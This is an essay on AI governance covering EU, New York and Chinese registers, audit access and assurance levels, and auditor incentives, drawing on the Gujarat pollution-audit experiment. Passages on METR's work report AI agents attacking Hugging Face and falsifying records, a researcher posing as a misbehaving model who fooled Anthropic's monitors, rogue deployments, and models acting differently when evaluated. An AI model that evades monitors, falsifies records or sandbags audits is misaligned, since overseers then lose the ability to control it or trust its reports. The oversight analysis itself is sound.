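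Being listed in the database does not mean a system has been approved. The Commission does not have to verify an entry before it appears, and a separate procedure called conformity assessment, which the provider often carries out itself, determines whether the system meets the Act's requirements. National authorities can investigate the system later.

Companies may have a legal duty to register AI systems in an EU database that is not yet open. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for systems with listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amendment did not move the separate article on registration, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* describes the registration duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. *EU's high-risk AI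 database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reported that the Commission would not open the database until the second half of 2027.

Even when the database opens, the hospital in the earlier example will probably not find its summariser there, because summarising notes is not a listed use, although sorting emergency patients by urgency is. The database will not list the general-purpose model underneath either. Hadfield and colleagues objected to a draft of the Act that would have put such models in a public register. The final version instead requires developers of the most powerful ones to notify the Commission.

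### Logs that the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The second group includes medical devices.

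Such logs could be important after an accident. If the hospital's summariser counted as high-risk and left out a drug allergy, investigators would want to know which version produced the summary, from which notes and when. The provider or the hospital keeps the logs, and authorities can ask for them, but they do not go into the EU database.

But the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The institute recommends giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier, so that a company can reconstruct how it produced a model. The logs would then cover the model's history as well as the system's operation. A company that read the Act more narrowly might record the time of every summary but not the model version, and discover only after an accident that it needed both.

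### Filing in China

China has two filing procedures, only one of which resembles ordinary registration. That procedure has applied since March 2022 to online services whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion. Within ten working days of launch, they must file the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report. If the documents are complete, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the filing.

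Generative AI receives closer scrutiny. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion, and in practice a company needs a successful filing before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The developer submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial branch. Officials there and in Beijing can test the service, ask for changes or withhold the filing number, so the procedure works much more like approval, though it is still called filing.

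A technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 indicates what the officials look for. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

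Most of the assessment concerns prohibited content, including political content, so a filing number is little help in judging whether a medical summary is accurate. Companies that build a product on somebody else's filed model usually complete a simpler local registration, and have to display the model's name and filing number. Hadfield and colleagues wanted customers to demand something close to this, but the filing number reflects a judgement about content, which their proposal would not have involved.

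| Register | What it lists | What the public can see | Does an official judge the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | large frontier developers | names of those that have filed | no |
| EU database | high-risk systems, including self-exempted ones | most entries | no |
| China, algorithms | algorithms of influential online services | part of each filing | no, mainly whether documents are complete |
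| China, generative AI | generative AI services for the public | names and filing numbers | yes, mainly for prohibited content |

### Objections to registration

The burden of registration depends on how much information the law requires. New York's statement of names and addresses is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, but it gives the state very little information about AI. The fuller entry that McKernon and colleagues propose would take more work, though a competent developer should already have most of the information. Deciding which models to include is harder. A threshold just above GPT-4 covered only a few models in 2023, but would now cover many that anybody can download. Thousands of people publish modified versions of such models, and a rule against using unregistered ones would have to specify which modifications need a new entry.

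Secrecy is harder to justify to a buyer. New York exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law. From 2028 DIGIT will produce an annual report with anonymised incident totals, but the Act requires it to send this only to the governor and certain legislators. Hadfield and colleagues defend confidentiality because it protects trade secrets, and some reports would also be useful to attackers. But a hospital or an insurer cannot base a decision on a filing it cannot read. Narayan suggests that New York share its reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would give more officials access but not buyers.

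Critics also worry about paper compliance, in which a developer files impeccable documents but changes nothing else. Registers that only accept filings cannot prevent this, but they do record which company made a statement, which helps a prosecutor if the statement later turns out to be false. New York goes somewhat further by prohibiting large developers from violating their own published safety frameworks, although developers still write these frameworks themselves and vague ones are easier to follow.

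A registration number can also make a product look safer than it is. A salesperson could truthfully tell the hospital that a developer is "registered with the New York State Department of Financial Services", and many buyers would hear this as an endorsement. Under American medical device rules, a manufacturer that uses its registration number to suggest official approval is guilty of misbranding. The RAISE Act has no equivalent rule. It would cost little to add one and to print a warning on the public list that the state has not assessed the companies' models.

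### Whether the registers are tamper-evident

None of these laws requires a tamper-evident register. New York's Act, the EU's articles on the database and on logging, and China's filing rules do not require hashes, digital signatures or an append-only log. An agency may still keep a history of changes on its own computers, but outsiders have to trust the agency to preserve it.

Officials usually have less reason to falsify a register than a vendor has to falsify its own log. A more likely problem is that legitimate updates can hide earlier entries. EU providers must keep their entries up to date, and New York developers can amend their incident reports. If a provider narrows a system's stated purpose the day after an accident, and the database shows only the latest version, the public cannot see the earlier one.

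Outsiders could fix part of this. Because the public entries in the EU database must be machine-readable, a newspaper or watchdog group could download them every day and have an outside service timestamp a hash of the download. This would make it easy to settle later disputes about what a public entry used to contain. In New York, where the important filings are confidential, DIGIT could give each developer a signed receipt containing a hash of its filing, and publish the hashes without the documents.

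DIGIT can also add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to require a hash of every frontier model that a developer releases or uses extensively internally. After an incident, investigators could then check whether the model they were given was the one described in the developer's reports.

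## What an independent audit adds

In New York and the European Union, a developer can file a statement that no official ever checks. An auditor's job is to check such statements, and they can do so by repeating a test, reading the records behind a figure or questioning the staff who made a decision. Even when a proof confirms a test score, someone still has to judge whether the score supports the company's conclusion.

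For example, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. This does not show that the conclusion was false. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its models were used, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and questions. Anthropic may have recorded all the answers accurately, but METR's objection was to what Anthropic inferred from them.

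Buck Shlegeris, of the non-profit Redwood Research, calls this work "evidence analysis" and distinguishes it from "fact generation", such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or trying to break into a company's network. The two probably take different skills, and Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation needs to do both. Much writing on audits treats them as one activity, which can lead a buyer to wrongly assume that a skilled tester has also judged whether the company's overall safety argument holds, or that a good critic of the argument has worked with the model directly.

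### From scope to publication

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope and objectives. If the hospital asked for an audit of its summariser, the auditor might agree to check whether the vendor ran the benchmark as described, whether it sold the version it tested, and whether it has fixed a known problem with drug allergies. The auditor also needs criteria to judge against, such as a law, a published standard or the vendor's own promises. Brundage and colleagues find that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough yet for the most advanced models.

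Like Bogen, they want auditors to set their thresholds before seeing any results. But auditors should be free to choose their own methods and to widen the scope when something unexpected turns up. Otherwise a company can keep the scope so narrow that it passes while a serious risk goes unexamined.

Auditors have to negotiate access because the company has secrets to protect. They may have to work on its premises or use laptops that it monitors. Auditors also need to protect their test questions. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected chips to keep both sides' information private, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

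The auditor then tests the company's claims, often by repeating some of its evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, reports that assessors usually repeat only evaluations whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Repeating an evaluation can expose mistakes in the original test, or show that a small change in the wording of a prompt changes the score.

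Interviews with staff help the auditor find out whether people follow the written procedures. For example, the vendor's log might show that a doctor approved every release of the summariser, but the doctor might tell the auditor that approvals were due on Friday afternoons and that there was never time to read the test results.

Finding what the company left out is harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the company's use of computing power with the models it has declared, sampling its logs at random, comparing its public documents with its private ones, and giving employees a protected way to report problems. They argue that if the company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors may do. This encourages companies to cooperate, but it can also lead auditors to judge a company harshly when its only fault is secrecy.

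Before publication, the company can correct factual errors and supply missing context. Brundage and colleagues want the company's objections and the auditor's answers on record, so that later readers can see whether the company persuaded the auditor to drop a bad finding. The final report should state the audit's scope, anything the auditor excluded and why, and the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The public may get a redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator receive the full one.

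### What different kinds of access reveal

"Black-box" access lets auditors see only a model's outputs. "White-box" access includes the weights and the calculations inside the model, and "grey-box" access includes some of these. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, interpret its behaviour better and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also wanted auditors to see documents about how the developer built and deployed the model. Brundage and colleagues, including Casper, would add access to staff and to records of how a company makes decisions.

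| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | send prompts and score the answers | faults that appear in normal use or under simple attacks |
| Outputs with safeguards off | test the model without its filters | what could happen if the safeguards failed |
| Weights and internal calculations | fine-tune the model and study how it reaches an answer | hidden abilities, or deliberate underperformance in tests |
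| Documents and logs | compare claims with test records, incident reports and computing use | selective reporting and undeclared training runs |
| Staff | ask how people made decisions | gaps between policy and practice |

An auditor who sees only the summariser's outputs needs just a few cases to prove that it omits drug allergies, but cannot prove that it never does. The auditor also cannot tell from outputs whether the vendor reported only its best run, but could learn this from the test logs or by interviewing engineers.

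Even complete access to one model can give a misleading picture of the company, since an auditor who examines only the best-known product may miss a riskier internal model. A company may also guard its public service well but store the weights on a poorly protected server, from which a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies. Similarly, if the hospital's vendor built the summariser on another company's model, an audit of the vendor is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model.

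Few auditors had this much access at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has, while a handful had early or privileged access. Developers did not always name their evaluators, which made it hard to ask what those evaluators had been able to see.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "audited" could mean three weeks of testing or years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost and feasibility figures are their January 2026 estimates, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

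| Level | Typical length | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months | most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 | already |
| AAL-2, moderate | months | that the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | several years | that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
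| AAL-4, very high | continuous | that nobody has found an unknown way round the checks | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor can catch obvious failures, but would probably miss an undisclosed model or a difference between the company's documents and its practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 that relied partly on the company's word. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, and its answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Such answers are useful because a company takes a risk if it lies to an auditor in writing, but they are still the company's own account.

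At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They repeat some of the company's tests, read samples of its training logs, interview staff from several departments and check that the model being audited is the one in use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to deceive could still hide a training run. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced general-purpose models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

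The two highest levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, using kinds of records and proofs that developers could also use without an auditor. AAL-3 requires detailed accounts of computing use, backed by cryptographic evidence such as proofs of training. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure, signed statements from its chips, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses as demanding as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Their date of late 2027 for AAL-4 looks optimistic because researchers have forged training records and extracted the keys that chips use to sign their statements.

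### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) assessed AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used the models. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements. METR accepts free access and computing from developers but no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

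METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) divides the question into three parts: what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR measured ability with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about real use. To judge whether the agents would attempt harm, it collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests.

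METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that rogue deployments that are harder to stop would become much more plausible within months.

Some audit work requires more access than a customer's account provides. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. Companies can read much of what a model writes while it reasons, so METR judged that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

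That reassurance depends partly on the companies' word, because METR used as evidence their statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If a company had trained its models to make their reasoning look harmless, reading the reasoning would be a weaker safeguard. In an update for its supporters, METR describes the report as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. This may well be true, but METR is describing its own work.

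The report is less useful to someone choosing between the four companies, and a hospital that has to pick one supplier gets little from it. Shlegeris notes that it leaves some information unattributed and is deliberately very hard to use for comparisons. Companies share more when the result will not put them at the bottom of a ranking. Giving up comparisons to get more information is sensible for a government that wants to know how dangerous the industry's internal models are.

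METR also presents the exercise as a model for assessments at regular intervals rather than at each product release. It ran a second exercise between August and October 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out an investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

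METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or concealed their actions. OpenAI chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and asked for one of the questions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded related behaviour during training since May and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The findings are therefore informative about the agents but provide very little evidence on whether OpenAI had been careful enough. Someone who knows only that "independent researchers investigated" could easily assume that they had assessed this too.

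The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although they could ask for data and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

The investigators received the data in stages, starting with about 80 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added about 200 more during the first visit, and late on the last day it provided the full set of messages the agents had sent one another. The investigators did not know how complete the transcripts were. On 3 August they proposed collecting a broader set, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

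During the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They could find the author of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the likely author of 99. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board.

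This is good auditing, and other auditors could copy it. But the third visit was OpenAI's decision. Without that visit, the investigators would have had to publish an account based on less than a third of the activity.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators' agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they expect some errors remain and could not rule out that the model had misled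 them. They write that people would have done better with enough time, but could not have finished in the time available.

The agents under test had also falsified some of the records, so reading them took independent judgement.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Both sides published on 26 August. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

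The auditors admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors would say this so openly, although anyone who needs a company's permission to return probably feels the same pressure.

The two METR projects do not fit the assurance levels neatly. At OpenAI, the investigators saw more raw evidence than an AAL-1 audit normally provides, but it concerned a single incident, and they could not test the main model. The Frontier Risk Report had a much broader scope and relied more on what the companies said. Neither came close to AAL-3, under which auditors may examine any system or decision they choose.

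### A trial with ordinary systems

Most organisations that use AI lack OpenAI's resources and need a cheaper procedure. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed one and tried it on two ordinary systems in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They call it "assurance", though it is an audit in the broader sense, because they associate audits with punishment after the event and want outsiders to help improve a system throughout its development.

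The assessor first identifies who leads, designs, develops, deploys and uses the system, and who is affected by it. The assessor then conducts interviews about every stage, from the system's original purpose to monitoring after launch. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documents, then rates both the process and its results on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

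For the hospital, one part of the scale would cover how the summariser fits into existing work. A vendor that had never asked how doctors write summaries today would rate as "lagging" on process. If the summariser were also worse than the existing method in every relevant respect, it would get the lowest rating for results as well. The ratings lead to one of four overall grades. The lowest applies when the assessor did not get enough access to judge, so a company cannot earn a better grade by withholding evidence.

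The researchers first tested the procedure on a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. They then tested it on a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people, including three who used the system. They also presented the procedure to six specialists in auditing and related work. Kim and colleagues report early evidence that different organisations can use the procedure and that it can find problems specific to a system.

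The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They applied their own procedure and used the first trial to develop the rating scale. The company had already withdrawn the document tool, and the housing system was still being tested. The procedure calls for the views of people who apply for housing, but none of the interviewees represented them. The six specialists judged the procedure after a ten-minute presentation and did not try it themselves. Nobody has yet shown that a system improves after such a review, and showing this would take a study lasting years.

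### Brevity, secrecy and goodwill

Developers generally accept outside assessment but want to limit it. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for it: confirming the developer's own results, testing a model by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Outsiders who supply expertise mainly help the company with its internal testing, so a buyer shouldn't count their work as an independent check. The Forum says that outside assessments complement but cannot replace internal safety work, and that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary".

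This limit is reasonable because every additional person who can see the weights or a list of weaknesses adds to the risk of a leak, and few organisations have both the expertise and the security to handle such material. But the developer usually decides what is necessary. At OpenAI, the investigators could not have known how little of the attack the first transcripts covered until they could compare them with the full set of messages. An auditor who receives only what the agreed questions seem to require is unlikely to discover that the questions were wrong.

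Confidentiality also makes audits hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR saw some of it through other work with the company, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. When an auditor draws a public conclusion from private evidence, readers have to trust the auditor's judgement as well as its honesty. They can reduce this risk by preferring auditors who publish the facts they can and say plainly which ones they must withhold.

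Longer stays would give auditors more time but put their independence at risk. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked several specialists about the idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

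Chiodo also wants auditors to have access mainly to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. This is hard to reconcile with his worry about friendships, since auditors who depend on conversations with staff will get to know them. Rotating the auditors might help, and so might a second team that reviews their findings without ever visiting the company.

Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo considers any right to redact a fatal weakness. That view goes too far, because a report that explained how to defeat a safeguard could do more harm than good. But it would be better for an independent person to decide disputed redactions than for the company to do so.

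The model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Some older models showed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor working openly inside a company might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and may not be able to tell.

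Even with more access and better methods, auditors still depend on developers' goodwill. METR lists 15 evaluations of models since March 2023, and it carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. An outsider can test the public version of a proprietary model without permission, but needs an invitation to see anything more. Where no law requires an audit, a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to invite anyone.

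## Who pays and licenses the auditors

Even if a law requires a developer to have an audit, an auditor that the developer picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose the client. Concern for reputation is supposed to prevent this. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it approved Enron's books, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving them.

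Better evidence on when an outside opinion deserves trust comes from an experiment with factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

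The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had sensible rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for inaccurate reports. They could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

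Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for them over two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
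- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

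Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect it. At these factories, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious.

Under the new rules, false reports of this kind were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80 per cent that left roughly 6 per cent of reports false. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, a modest improvement compared with the usual spread of readings. The dirtiest factories improved most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so honest reports put these factories at the most risk.

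Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully under the new rules. All of these firms were certified by the state, so certification alone had not been enough to make them report truthfully.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that each would have been weak without the others. A factory can cancel out higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeats the readings. Repeated readings do little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to find clients, and assigning auditors at random does little if the fee does not cover the work. Non-experimental evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year.

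### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers choose and pay their auditors, and a regulator could copy much of the remedy. In the hospital example, it could assign the vendor an auditor, pay the auditor from a fund that all vendors contribute to, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. An auditor who had copied the vendor's 94 per cent without running the benchmark would then risk being caught.

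A very low price could also be a warning sign. An auditor that offered to examine an advanced AI company for $50,000, far less than Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate of $300,000, might be planning to skip some tests.

Paying for accuracy would be harder. Laboratories have standard methods for measuring a pollutant in water, so a second reading is a fair check on the first. But two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's safety argument holds, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage them to write what they expect other auditors to write. The Gujarat formula therefore suits the repeatable parts of an audit, such as a benchmark run, but not the conclusions.

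The market for AI audits is also much smaller than the one in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and few outsiders are qualified to examine them. Random assignment could send a specialist in biological weapons to judge a company's defences against hackers. Frequent changes of auditor would also let more people see each developer's secrets.

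Auditors can face pressure from developers even when developers don't pay them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs developers to invite it back. Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove that dependence, but having a regulator assign them would. The regulator would also need enforcement powers. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it often penalised violations. Without that threat, honest reports might not have led to cleaner factories.

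Factories in the experiment still knew in advance when the auditor would come and could run their pollution controls properly that day. An AI developer could similarly prepare a more cautious version of its model for an audit.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has the longest record of compulsory AI audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city does not assign or license the auditors.

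The audits centre on the ratio of the tool's selection rate for one group to its highest selection rate for any group. If the tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. However, employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or has no tool that it covers. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The discretion also makes the good results hard to interpret,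 since an employer with a bad one could decide that the law did not apply and publish nothing.

Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible. The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the review found inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The department also did little to look for violations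 itself, which was a serious gap because applicants who do not know that software screened them are unlikely to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The New York record suggests that many audits are missing. It doesn't show whether the published ones are honest, because neither study repeated the auditors' calculations.

### The laws and bills of 2026

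Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same computing-power and revenue thresholds as New York State's law on AI developers.

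California passed two laws about auditors on 9 September. One sets up official recognition for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The other creates a register of AI auditors (official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026).

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside review. Companies above a certain size would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their published safety frameworks. The largest would also need a federally licensed organisation to judge whether those frameworks and their safeguards are good enough. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that members of both parties introduced the bill on 23 July and that it went to committee. In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of it, including the outside reviews.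 This was the first time the company had supported such a federal requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

| Measure | Who selects and pays the auditor | Guaranteed access | What the public sees | Who can discipline the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | the developer | all materials reasonably necessary | a summary and a redacted report | nobody under the Act, which penalises only developers |
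| California SB 813 | the company that wants the assessment | none | the state's criteria for verifiers | a state agency, which can suspend or end recognition |
| California AB 1405 | the auditor's client | none listed in the official digest | the auditor's registration details | the same agency, which can remove the auditor from the register |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | the developer | materials, records, staff and systems | a summary and a redacted report | no licensing body |
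| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | the developer, from licensed organisations | materials, records, staff and systems | a summary and a redacted report | the Commerce Department, which can revoke the licence |

Virginia has no rules for licensing AI auditors yet. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study such licensing and recommend legislation, which the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027.

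#### Illinois

The Illinois audits, which start in 2028, cover whether a developer has published what the Act requires and followed its own safety framework. An auditor must have relevant expertise, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, would count.

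These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest but leave the one that Duflo and colleagues studied. A developer can still put pressure on an auditor without making payment conditional, because it can hire a different one next year. It also has a strong reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a report that it broke its own framework could help the attorney general sue it for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The Act does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor, whereas even Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit.

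The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It receives the report first and has 30 days to publish it, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. State officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy, so they would have trouble telling whether a developer had used a claim of secrecy to redact an embarrassing finding.

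#### California

California has done almost the opposite of Illinois. It will regulate auditors, but neither of its new laws requires an AI developer to hire one.

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write criteria for recognising verification organisations. The agency must consider their expertise, their independence from the companies they assess and how they handle conflicts of interest. The organisations may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency can withdraw recognition for reasons including misleading reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but the law does not require it to publish what it finds about a model.

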